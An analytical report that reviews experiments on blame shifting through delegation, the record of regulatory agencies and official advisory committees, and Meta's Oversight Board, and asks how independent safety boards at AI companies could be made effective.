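The result also depends on the details of the game. In another version, the first player could let an intermediary take money from the poorer player. Participants took $4.08 from a first player who made $10 without the intermediary and $3.67 from one who made it through the intermediary, but the difference was not statistically significant. Coffman suggests that people may find taking money more outrageous than keeping it, which could cancel out the benefit of acting indirectly. He tested this with 24 participants by changing how the game was described. Participants again took less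 from first players who used the intermediary, but the difference was clear only when the first player made the full $10.

A more basic objection to all these games is that people may not think it is wrong to split somebody else's money unequally. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill, 2015) raises this objection and avoids the problem by asking about blame directly. Participants read short accounts of Congress delegating policy decisions to an agency, then rated how much blame each deserved. They blamed Congress significantly less when it acted through an agency that was effectively powerless to change the outcome than when it brought about the same outcome itself. Rating blame cost participants nothing, whereas receivers in Zurich had to pay to punish. But the effect was in the same direction with both methods, which makes it less likely to be just a quirk of dividing money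 in a laboratory.

A real case also suggests that delegating a decision can shift blame. Merck sold the rights to a cancer drug to a smaller firm, Ovation, which then raised the price more than tenfold. According to Oexl, the public generally did not hold Merck responsible, even though a high enough sale price could have left Ovation little choice but to raise the price. The case also appears in Coffman's work and in *Dirty work, clean hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009). Because it wasn't an experiment, we don't know how people would have reacted if Merck had raised the price itself.

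### Surveys about public services

Delegation has had much smaller effects in surveys about more familiar failures. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues asked 1,000 people to imagine living in an English town and showed them photographs of its badly damaged streets. Four groups of 250 each read a different description of how the town managed its repairs, then rated how much they blamed local politicians from 0 to 100.

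| What participants learnt about street repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed them | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private company managed them under contract | 77.9 |

Politicians who delegated the repairs to an internal unit got 4.2 points less blame than those who managed the repairs themselves (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). Hiring a private company reduced blame by 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. James and colleagues concluded that politicians can reduce blame by delegating inside government but not by contracting out.

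The results don't support so strong a contrast. The two reductions in blame were not significantly different from each other, so contracting out may work about as well as internal delegation. Neither arrangement reduced blame below the level for politicians about whom participants had no such information. Politicians got more blame when people knew they were personally involved, and delegation may have helped only by removing that extra blame.

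Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. They found that hiring a private company did reduce blame, though the effects of delegation were typically weaker in the two East Asian settings. The larger sample makes this better evidence on contracting than the original study. The finding on contracting is also more relevant to AI companies, because an outside auditor is more like a private contractor than a local government department.

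The survey effects are much smaller than those in the laboratory. Politicians' blame fell by about 5% when the internal unit managed repairs instead of them, compared with reductions of 18% in Coffman's main game and 69% in Zurich. One likely reason is that politicians in Normaltown were still responsible for paying for the repairs and choosing who would manage them, while the first player in Zurich had done nothing except delegate. A company that designs, sells and profits from an AI product is more like the politicians, so I would not expect a board to remove most of its blame.

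### When delegation backfires

Delegating can also make things worse for the person who does it. After the European banking crisis of 2010 to 2012, governments gave the EU some authority to supervise their banks. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, expected this to protect national governments from blame when a bank failed. They tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. The 1,724 participants in Germany chose between imaginary political parties. The features included whether the party was in government, what had recently happened to the banks, and how much authority over them the EU had.

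A bailout paid for by taxpayers reduced support for governing parties by between 12 and 18 percent, and the loss was larger when the EU dominated supervision. Sadeh and colleagues divided participants by gender, region, education, political leaning and other characteristics, and found no group among whom delegation helped the government. The loss was especially large for governments hostile to the EU, which could lose more than half their vote. Perhaps voters thought it hypocritical for such a government to have left the supervision of its banks to the EU.

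Sadeh and colleagues chose Germany as a hard test because it already had an independent national supervisor and had been reluctant to hand over authority. Governments elsewhere might therefore benefit more from delegating. The study also measured support for parties, which can fall for reasons other than blame. Still, the result is a warning to companies that people may resent the decision to delegate.

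Companies also delegate the job of delivering bad news. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, studied this with 868 participants in Spain, using the same fair and unfair splits as in Zurich but with €20. The first player always chose the split, and a second player, the spokesperson, could at most announce it, using one of two prepared messages. For an unfair split, the choice was between a message of regret and a message that the first player needed the money and the receivers would have done the same.

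When receivers could punish the two players separately, 45% punished somebody if the first player announced the unfair split, and 66% did if the spokesperson announced it. When they had to punish both players equally, 56% punished if the first player announced it and 51% if the spokesperson did, not a significant difference. Using a spokesperson therefore backfired only when blame could be shifted from one player to the other.

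Garofalo and Rott attribute this to what the message said rather than who delivered it. Where receivers could punish the players separately, 24 of 31 spokespersons expressed regret, compared with 4 of 32 first players. Receivers punished after 70% of the regretful messages and 44% of the others, perhaps because they saw the regret as an attempt to avoid responsibility. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the message and the person delivering it. When the first player could choose whether to use a spokesperson and receivers could punish separately, every spokesperson expressed regret and no first player did. Across all the versions with separate punishment, the difference in punishment between the two messages was also not significant among spokespersons alone or first players alone.

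Receivers took an average of €1.14 from the spokespersons, who had no control over the split, compared with €1.58 from the first players who had made the decision. An adviser who agrees to explain a company's decision after an accident may therefore take a large share of the blame without reducing the company's share.

### What the experiments leave out

The most important case missing from these experiments is a board that objects in public. The intermediaries made a decision, carried one out or announced one. None could warn people that a decision was wrong and then, if the first player went ahead anyway, tell those who were harmed. Suppose the medicines company's advisers publicly ask for two more months of testing and the managers refuse. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, the managers would be fully responsible for any death that the extra testing would have prevented. The public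 would also know that the managers had been warned. The company would probably get at least as much blame as it would without a board, but these experiments provide no direct evidence for that.

These experiments also provide little evidence about advice. In most of them, someone else makes the decision or at least carries it out, whereas an advisory body such as OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI leaves the decision with the company. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that firms may also hire consultants, who only advise, partly to shift blame, but they did not test what happens when someone asks for advice and then decides alone. People might blame the adviser for approving a bad decision, or they might think whoever made the decision should answer for it.

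Participants in the laboratory also knew exactly what each player could do. The public rarely knows what a company's board can do, which could help or hurt the company. People may assume that an impressive panel of doctors had the power to stop a product, and blame the doctors when the product kills someone. If they have never heard of the panel, they may blame the company whose name is on the product.

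The delegates in Zurich differed from most outside experts in two other ways. They earned 9 points from an unfair split and 5 from a fair one, so receivers had good reason to think them greedy. A board member with no shares in the company gains much less from a risky release, and might get less blame for approving it. But the delegates were also assigned their roles at random and could not refuse the decision. Experts choose to join a board and can resign, so people may be less forgiving of them.

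The stakes were also small. Receivers in Zurich lost four points, worth twelve francs, when someone chose the unfair split. Coffman's results suggest that an intermediary may give less protection when people find an act more outrageous, and a death is far more outrageous than an unfair split of a few francs. However, a death also makes people more eager to find someone responsible, which could increase the blame on both the board and the company.

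A fairly inexpensive survey could answer some of these questions. Every participant would read about the same death caused by the medicines assistant, then divide the blame between the managers and the advisers. Some would read that there was no panel, and others that the panel had approved the release, objected in private, or objected in public before the launch. Half of those who read about a panel would also learn whether it had the power to stop the release. If this information made no difference to how people divided the blame, a powerless panel could protect a company from blame as much as one with a veto.

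## The record of regulatory agencies and official advisory committees

Governments have used outside bodies for much longer than AI companies have. Many of these bodies publish their advice, so anyone can compare it with what officials then did. Officials have sometimes overruled a body that objected in public, a situation the experiments on blame did not include.

Regulators are an imperfect comparison for company safety boards. A regulator depends on politicians but oversees somebody else, and the politicians may want it to be strict. A safety board oversees the same managers who usually appoint and pay it, so it probably needs stronger protection than a regulator to be equally independent.

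### Scoring independence on paper

Political scientists measure formal independence by giving an agency points for its written rules. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) scored 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). Each score is the average of five parts, which cover the agency head, the other board members, relations with government and parliament, control over money and staff, and the agency's powers.

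Each rule within a part has its own score. A term of more than eight years for the agency head scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. The dismissal rule scores 1 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will. An agency also scores lower if the government pays for it or can overturn its decisions. The average regulator scored 0.41 and the highest 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating instead of a separate agency.

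The same index can be used to score the five advisers to the company with the medicines assistant, with the managers standing in for the government and the shareholders for parliament. Suppose the advisers have one-year terms that the managers can renew or end at will. The rules state that the panel is independent, require its members to be independent and bar them from other jobs at the company. The panel organises its own meetings and sends the managers a yearly report for information, but has no obligations to the shareholders. The company controls the panel's budget and staff, and can ignore its advice.

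The table compares this panel with two others. One has nonrenewable six-year terms, and the managers can dismiss its members only for reasons unrelated to policy. The other has the original one-year terms but can veto releases, and nobody can overturn its veto. The items within each part have equal weight.

| Part of the index | Advisory panel | With secure terms | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
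| Chair | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Other advisers | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Relations with managers and shareholders | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Money and staff | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Powers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The panel with secure terms scores higher than the average European regulator, although managers can ignore everything it recommends. The panel with a veto scores higher still, although managers can dismiss its members the day before a vote. Averaging hides these weaknesses because a high score on one part offsets a zero on another. A company could therefore cite a respectable score as proof that its board is independent, while keeping the power to ignore the board's advice or dismiss its members.

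In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Christopher Hanretty and Christel Koop tried to improve on this kind of index by separating an agency's powers from its independence and using data from 175 agencies worldwide to estimate how much weight each rule should get. A rule gets a high weight if it distinguishes well between agencies that are more and less independent on paper. For example, a ban on the agency head holding other public offices has a weight of 1.52, while the source of the agency's funding has a weight of only 0.13. They dropped the rules on who appoints the head and the board because these fitted the overall pattern badly. The weights only describe how written rules relate to one another, so a low weight doesn't mean that funding has little effect on how an agency behaves.

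### Whether the rules predict behaviour

Gilardi asked whether formal independence leads to real independence or is just a "ceremony" that makes policymakers look legitimate. To find out, researchers need to measure how agencies behave, which is much harder than obtaining their rules.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, measured the independence of 87 European agencies using the careers of 321 chief executives. Their first measure is the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. Greece's financial markets regulator scored 20% because it lost its chief executive after one of five changes of government, in 2004, when the new government replaced the whole board. The second measure is turnover, calculated as one divided by chief executives' average tenure in years. They put the two measures on a common scale,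 averaged them and counted agencies with lower scores as more independent.

One study found that regulators' formal independence was an important predictor of their actual independence, as were the rule of law and the number of veto players, the people or parties who must agree before the government can act. A government that needs the consent of a coalition partner will find it harder to punish a regulator.

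An earlier study by Martino Maggetti of agencies in ten Western European countries reached a different conclusion. According to Hanretty and Koop, Maggetti attributed actual independence to an agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players, and did not find formal independence to be an important factor. *The independence of regulatory authorities* takes the middle position that statutes shape an agency's autonomy but do not fully determine it. That seems the safest reading of the evidence, since Hanretty and Koop compared many more agencies than Maggetti but used a cruder measure.

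An obedient chief executive may also keep the job for a long time, which is a problem for their measure. Hanretty and Koop therefore examined the 26 chief executives who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen of them ran agencies where no change of chief executive had closely followed a change of government, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. For instance, the first head of Sweden's environmental agency successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. This is some evidence that the longest-serving heads did not keep their jobs through obedience, but it is weaker evidence about the rest.

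Hanretty and Koop found that governments dismissed few agency chief executives. Far more often, a government that wanted a different one waited for the term to end and did not renew it. Some observers thought British ministers got rid of the head of the Office of Fair Trading this way because he had refused to open politically motivated inquiries. A safety board whose members want another term has the same weakness, even if the company has promised never to dismiss them. A single long term would give them less reason to please the managers.

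### Whether an agency takes the blame

Blame shifting can help keep an agency independent. Hanretty and Koop point out that politicians who want a regulator to take the blame have a reason not to interfere, because interfering would make them responsible for the decision again. Similarly, managers who want to tell angry customers that the safety board made them withdraw a feature would be less credible if they were known to have overruled the board recently.

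However, delegation in Europe suggests that avoiding blame is not the main reason governments create independent regulators. Gilardi found that regulators of telecommunications and electricity were on average about twice as independent as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. If governments mainly wanted to escape blame, I would expect the reverse, since a bad decision about a medicine is more likely to kill someone. The result fits Majone's argument that governments delegate to reassure investors. There are exceptions, such as Sweden's medicines regulator, which scored 0.69 for independence, compared with 0.44 for Spain's electricity regulator. Gilardi suggests that blame shifting may help explain why some regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment are so independent.

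Gilardi also found that governments facing a moderate risk of losing power to opponents with different views tended to create more independent regulators, presumably to make their policies harder to reverse. Where power changed hands very often, regulators were less independent, perhaps because each party expected to return to office soon and didn't want regulators limiting what it could do. A founder who expects investors to take over an AI company has a similar reason to set up a strong safety board first.

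These findings are about why governments delegate, and it is harder to tell from the historical record whether delegating shifts blame. Governments may create agencies where they expect the most trouble, so a minister with an agency could get more blame than one without, even if the agency deflected some of it. Creating an agency also changes who answers reporters' questions and which failures become public. The education secretary resigned after the English exam failure that Hood and colleagues studied, which is at least a reason not to assume that delegation will protect the person at the top.

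### Advice the drug regulator can decline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on some new drugs, but it can decide against their advice. Decisions that follow a committee's vote are weak evidence of its influence, because the agency and its advisers review the same data and would often reach the same conclusion independently. Decisions that go against the vote are better evidence of how much influence the committee has.

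The US Food and Drug Administration has a good deal of control over which questions its advisers see. A 2007 law requires it to refer drugs with new active ingredients to an advisory committee, but it can skip this step if it explains why.

The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, shows how much can depend on the question an agency puts to its advisers. Biogen had run two large trials, only one of which seemed to show a benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on the ground that it removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument.

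Three of the advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval probably the worst in recent American history. Two congressional committees investigated the agency's dealings with Biogen, and Medicare restricted coverage of the drug largely to patients in clinical trials. The FDA could hardly claim that independent experts had supported its decision, because the vote was public. In this case at least, public advice left the blame with the people who made the decision but did not stop them from making it. A company's managers would have even more reason to go ahead against advice, since they make money by releasing the product.

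### Compulsory review of nuclear reactors

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, so it resembled an AI company more closely than most regulators do. In June 1956 its committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that there was not enough information to be confident that the Fermi reactor could operate at its planned site near Detroit without endangering the public. The commission kept this advice from the public and issued a construction permit two months later.

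Members of Congress were angry when they learnt of the committee's doubts, and in 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law. The commission now had to send it every application for a power reactor and publish the committee's report on each, but could still reject its advice.

The reactor was built and suffered a partial meltdown in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow. Nobody was hurt. The committee had advised ten years earlier that nobody yet knew enough to be confident, so the accident doesn't prove it right. The case is better evidence about the rules for handling such advice, because the experts had little influence over the permit while their advice was secret and optional, and Congress thought publication and compulsory review were worth writing into law.

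These rules still leave room to weaken the committee. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing in 1975. The order called for cutting the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and focusing its licence reviews on truly novel or noteworthy questions. An executive order cannot repeal the 1957 law, so it could not end compulsory review. But a smaller committee that has to read the same applications will have less time for each one. The medicines company could also limit its advisers' time by sending them every safety file, as its rules require, but only four days before launch.

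### Investigators who cannot enforce

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. It has its own investigators and can subpoena evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on what an airline or railway chooses to hand over. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal.

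The board reports that recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. This is impressive for a body with no power to enforce them, but the figure depends on how the board counts. The board decides whether a response was acceptable when it closes a recommendation, and it can accept an alternative measure. The figure excludes recommendations that are still open. If the board had made 100 recommendations, closed 60 and judged 48 of those responses acceptable, its adoption rate would be 80%, even though recipients had acted acceptably on fewer than half of its recommendations.

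The rate also gives every adopted recommendation the same weight, regardless of its importance or how long adoption took. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that would stop a train automatically when its driver missed a signal. Congress did not require such technology on major lines until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

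A company could easily publish a similar figure for its safety board. To interpret it, outsiders would need a list of the recommendations, with the date and substance of the company's response to each. Even then, the board might have learnt to recommend only what the managers were likely to accept.

### Dismissing the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its advice has consequences that most advice lacks, because several other laws refer to it. Government lawyers list some of these consequences in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). Private insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, and a federal programme that buys vaccines for children uses the committee's list.

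These laws gave the committee influence, which made it more valuable to control. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he began appointing replacements. The new committee voted to stop recommending that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and the CDC adopted the change. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

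Medical organisations sued, and the federal judge, Murphy (2026), found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that both the new appointments and the January changes were probably unlawful. A federal law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and the committee's charter requires expertise in vaccines or immunisation. By Murphy's count, at most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Murphy also ruled that the CDC could not bypass the committee when it changed the schedule.

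The ruling suspended the January changes and the new committee's votes, and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. The government appealed only the block on its appointees, according to Raymond (2026), *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. At a hearing on 6 October, some appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had adequately justified that part of the order.

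The committee has lacked enough members to make recommendations, and by the time of the hearing it had not met since the March ruling. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reports that Rochelle Walensky, a former head of the CDC, later said at a medical conference that the committee still could not meet. A new charter in June also narrowed its role in recommending vaccines. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

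The law therefore made it harder to appoint unqualified people to the committee but did not keep qualified members on it. A company's safety board would usually have even less protection. The medical organisations could sue because a statute regulates federal advisory committees, and no equivalent statute covers a company's own advisory council. Unless the company has given someone else a right to enforce the council's rules, it could probably replace all the members in a day and keep the council's name, and customers who trusted the old council might not notice.

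### Trump v. Slaughter

Members of many American regulatory commissions had stronger protection than the vaccine advisers. By law, the president could remove them only for cause, which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld this kind of rule in 1935. President Trump dismissed dozens of these officials anyway, including Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

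On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The three dissenting judges argued that the majority had unsettled more than a century of law and practice. One judge in the majority, Neil Gorsuch, joined them in suggesting that Congress might never have given the agencies so much power if it had known that the president could control them.

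In a separate case on the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection against removal without cause and citing the bank's distinct history. Trump claimed to have cause for firing one of the governors, Lisa Cook, but the Court found that the administration had failed to let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). This protection is much stronger with a right to a hearing, since otherwise whoever wants to remove an official can simply claim to have cause.

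The ruling's effect on bodies that mainly advise or investigate is less clear. The majority described issuing rules, deciding cases and suing in court as uses of executive power. The National Transportation Safety Board mostly makes recommendations, but it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, so its members may not be protected from removal either.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways for Congress to limit a president's control over these agencies. Congress could require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before an agency acts. The Senate could then block the agency from acting by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. Such rules are useful when inaction is the safer outcome. If the vaccine committee can't act, nobody updates the recommendations.

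The constitutional argument does not apply to private companies, so *Slaughter* does not prevent an AI company from promising to dismiss members of its safety board only for cause. But the case shows that a protection can last ninety years and still disappear once someone powerful enough is determined to challenge it.

### Applying the agency model to AI companies

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2024) argues that AI companies should copy some of these protections. He starts with the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Caputo concludes that a strong board is necessary but not sufficient, and that the safety staff below it need independence too.

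His main example is how OpenAI assessed dangerous capabilities at the time. The Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a problem to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the written rules protected nobody from removal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it depended on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

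Caputo proposes that the company protect members of both groups from removal, give the board the power to approve appointments, and fund safety work with money that does not depend on the company's growth. The model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and which funds itself from interest on government securities. These changes would make employees more like members of an external board, although they would still work for the company.

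The public record most strongly supports protection from removal. Cook kept her seat, while the vaccine advisers, who had less protection, lost theirs in a day. But a ban on dismissal would do little for someone whose term ends within a year, so Caputo's proposal would work much better with long terms that the company cannot renew. It would also have to be enforceable. If the protection is only a clause in an employment contract, the company can probably dismiss the employee and pay compensation, which would be a small expense compared with the profit from a major model. A rule that no dismissal takes effect until independent directors have heard the employee's side would be harder to evade.

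Board approval of appointments would help only if the directors were willing to refuse the chief executive's choices. Caputo's own example gives some reason to doubt that they would be, since most of the directors who had opposed Altman were off the board within days. The case for separate funding is plausible but has less evidence. The 2025 order on nuclear regulation suggests that officials who can't abolish a review will try to shrink it, and a guaranteed budget would make that harder.

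Caputo does not propose that companies publish their safety teams' advice, which seems to me the largest gap in the argument. Congress made the reports of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers public after the commission overruled them in secret. Because the FDA's advisers voted in public on aducanumab, the agency faced years of criticism for overruling them. Even a safety team with excellent job security can lose every argument without anyone outside the company finding out if it reports only to the board. Staff may write less frankly if their advice is published, and some findings could help people misuse a model, but a company could withhold the dangerous details and still publish the recommendation.

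Caputo acknowledges that these protections would slow companies down, and that the courts were already turning against independent agencies before *Slaughter*. He also thinks external regulation would still be necessary, and that even strong institutions might fail under enough pressure. A company that adopted his proposals would have to plan for that pressure, including for empty seats on the safety body. If the rules allow a release to go ahead whenever the body cannot meet, managers who cannot dismiss its members could wait for the members' terms to expire and appoint no replacements.

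## The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board security from dismissal and a separate budget, two of the protections that Caputo proposes for safety staff. The board's history therefore gives some indication of what these protections can achieve at a company. It is also unusually easy to study, because the board publishes its rulings and advice, and Meta publishes its replies.

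Mark Zuckerberg first suggested a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" in April 2018, a little over a week before his first hearing in Congress. Facebook was then trying to recover from the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and revelations about Russian influence operations. Noah Feldman, the law professor who had proposed the idea to the company, wanted a counterweight to the pressure on platforms to censor. Zuckerberg put more weight on independence, and wrote that the board would keep too much decision-making from concentrating in the company's teams. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) offers a charitable reading, that Zuckerberg wanted to give up power so that people could trust the result, and a cynical one, that he wanted somebody else to handle the decisions that caused him the most trouble.

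### How a case moves through the board

One of the board's first cases began when Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer symptoms because it contained nudity. Users who have lost an appeal inside Meta can turn to the board, which chooses the cases it hears. After the board selected this case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board refused to drop the case, reasoning that Meta could otherwise escape review by correcting mistakes at the last minute.

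After choosing a case, the board sends Meta questions about its rules and how it applied them. Meta answered 86% of these questions fully in 2022, according to Douek. But Meta can refuse if it decides the board does not reasonably need the information, and the board cannot compel it to answer.

A panel of members then decides whether Meta's treatment of the post was consistent with the company's own rules and values, paying particular attention to freedom of expression. In practice the board relies mainly on international human rights law, and it has overturned at least one decision because Meta's rule fell short of that standard. Meta has promised to carry out the ruling on the post, though the board's charter provides no way to enforce this. Meta is also supposed to apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context if that is technically and operationally feasible. As of Douek's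 article, neither Meta nor the board had published how often Meta did so.

The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's general rules and systems. Meta can decline these but must reply publicly within 60 days. In the breast cancer case, Meta responded by introducing software that was better at recognising such posts. Over 28 days in 2023, the software sent an additional 1,000 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years.

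Meta can also ask the board for advice on a policy without referring a particular post. It keeps more control over these requests and can withdraw them. In 2022 it withdrew a request about the war in Ukraine, against the board's wishes.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Only the trustees can remove a member. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, as one of those first members explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The 21 current members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three, and the trustees approve each renewal.

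These protections are strong while the trust has money, but it covers the board's operations only up to 2027, and Meta is still its only contributor. Meta could let the funding run out without breaking any promise, much as governments wait for a regulator's term to end. The members therefore have some reason to keep Meta willing to pay, even though Meta can't dismiss them.

### What the board cannot review

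Meta kept most of its business outside the board's authority. At first the board could hear only complaints about posts Meta had removed. In April 2021 it gained the power to review posts Meta had left up. When Douek wrote, it could not review decisions about accounts, advertising, events or groups, or about which posts the platforms promote. It also had no say over the design of the platforms' features.

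The equivalent for the medicines assistant would be a panel that could correct a particular answer about a dose, but could not decide whether the assistant should discuss doses or when to release an update. Such a panel could do useful work for years without ruling on the decisions most likely to kill someone.

This limit has loosened a little. In 2026 the board began a pilot to review some of Meta's decisions to remove or restrict accounts. In June it said a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

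The board also hears very few cases. In 2022 it received an average of 3,537 appeals a day, while Meta acted on about 35.6 million pieces of content a day, or roughly 10,000 for every appeal. By the middle of 2023 the board had issued only 45 decisions, nearly all of them after its own deadlines. Its influence therefore depends heavily on its recommendations.

### What the 75% figure counts

The board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that by the board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". The five-year review states that Meta has implemented 75%, without that qualification.

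If partial adoptions count toward the adoption rate, the number of recommendations Meta fully adopted could be much lower than the rate suggests. The rate would be 75% if Meta had fully adopted 225 of 300 recommendations, but also if it had fully adopted 100, partly adopted 125 and declined the other 75.

The board's data team does its own tracking and asks Meta for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented. This is better than accepting the company's word, but the team still depends on Meta for much of the proof. Nobody outside Meta and the board seems to have done a complete recount. Douek comes closest to an independent check, by comparing some of Meta's labels with what the company did.

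Meta originally said it was committed to action even when it only pointed to something it was already doing. After Douek criticised this, Meta introduced a separate label, "work Meta already does", but other labels still overstated its response to recommendations. The table compares six recommendations with Meta's responses, as Douek and the board describe them.

| What the board recommended | What Meta did |
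|---|---|
| Translate its rules for users into Punjabi | Translated them, apparently sooner than it otherwise would have |
| Tell users when a government has asked for the removal of their post | Agreed, and now tells them unless the law forbids it |
| Have outsiders examine its moderation of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | Commissioned a study, which found harm to Palestinian users' freedom of expression |
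| Increase its investment in digital literacy | Continued its existing programmes and called this full implementation |
| Develop a way to evaluate its election work, and share the measures | Announced a framework with eight parts in 2025 and reported the recommendation as implemented |
| Investigate its own role in the false claims of election fraud before the attack of 6 January 2021 | Did not do so in any meaningful way |

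A count gives these equal weight, although translating a rulebook costs Meta little and investigating its part in an attack on Congress could have been very damaging. The election framework is an especially doubtful success. The five-year review includes it among the board's achievements, along with an admission that the board had not yet seen Meta use it. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election enforcement worked.

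It is also hard to know what Meta would have done without the board. Meta's staff may have been planning some of the changes already, and both organisations benefit when the board gets the credit. The strongest evidence of influence comes from reforms that Meta had long resisted. Civil society groups had spent years asking Meta to be more open about government requests and calling for scrutiny of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, but they made little progress until the board took up both subjects.

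The board's figures on its binding rulings also need careful interpretation. It overturned Meta's decisions 70% of the time in its first year, but this doesn't necessarily mean the two were often in conflict, because Meta often agrees that it made a mistake as soon as the board picks a case. In 2022 Meta did so in 32 of the 50 cases on the board's shortlist. When the board later overturns such a decision, it usefully corrects an error that might otherwise have stood, but it doesn't force Meta to do something it opposes.

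The board does sometimes disagree with Meta. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, Meta had decided to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, but the board ruled that Facebook must take it down because it contained hate speech against refugees. Rulings for removal used to be rare. Douek found only eight cases up to mid-2023, not counting Trump's suspension, in which the board thought a post should come down.

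Douek's deeper objection is that the board measured whether Meta changed its rules, not whether the changes helped anyone. The board has since published more evidence on effects. Meta used to treat "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", as a threat against Iran's supreme leader. After the board persuaded Meta to allow the phrase in the context of protests, posts containing it rose by 29% on the Instagram accounts and pages measured. After Meta relaxed another rule, the daily number of posts with over 50,000 views that contained the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", rose by 19.5%. These figures suggest that the board's advice changed what people could say. They don't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of news events, and people will disagree about whether more such posts are an improvement.

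### The suspension of Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Zuckerberg said the suspension would last indefinitely, and for at least two weeks. Meta referred the decision to the board on 21 January.

The referral alone doesn't show whether Meta wanted to shift blame or bind itself. Any answer was certain to anger millions of people, so a company that wanted to shift blame would have referred the question. It was also one of the most important decisions about speech that Meta had ever made, so a company that wanted to bind itself would have referred it too.

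The board received 9,666 public comments. In May it upheld the restrictions on Trump's account but objected to a penalty with no fixed end. It declined to choose a different penalty itself and gave Meta six months to decide. In June Meta set the suspension at two years, and in early 2023 it let Trump return.

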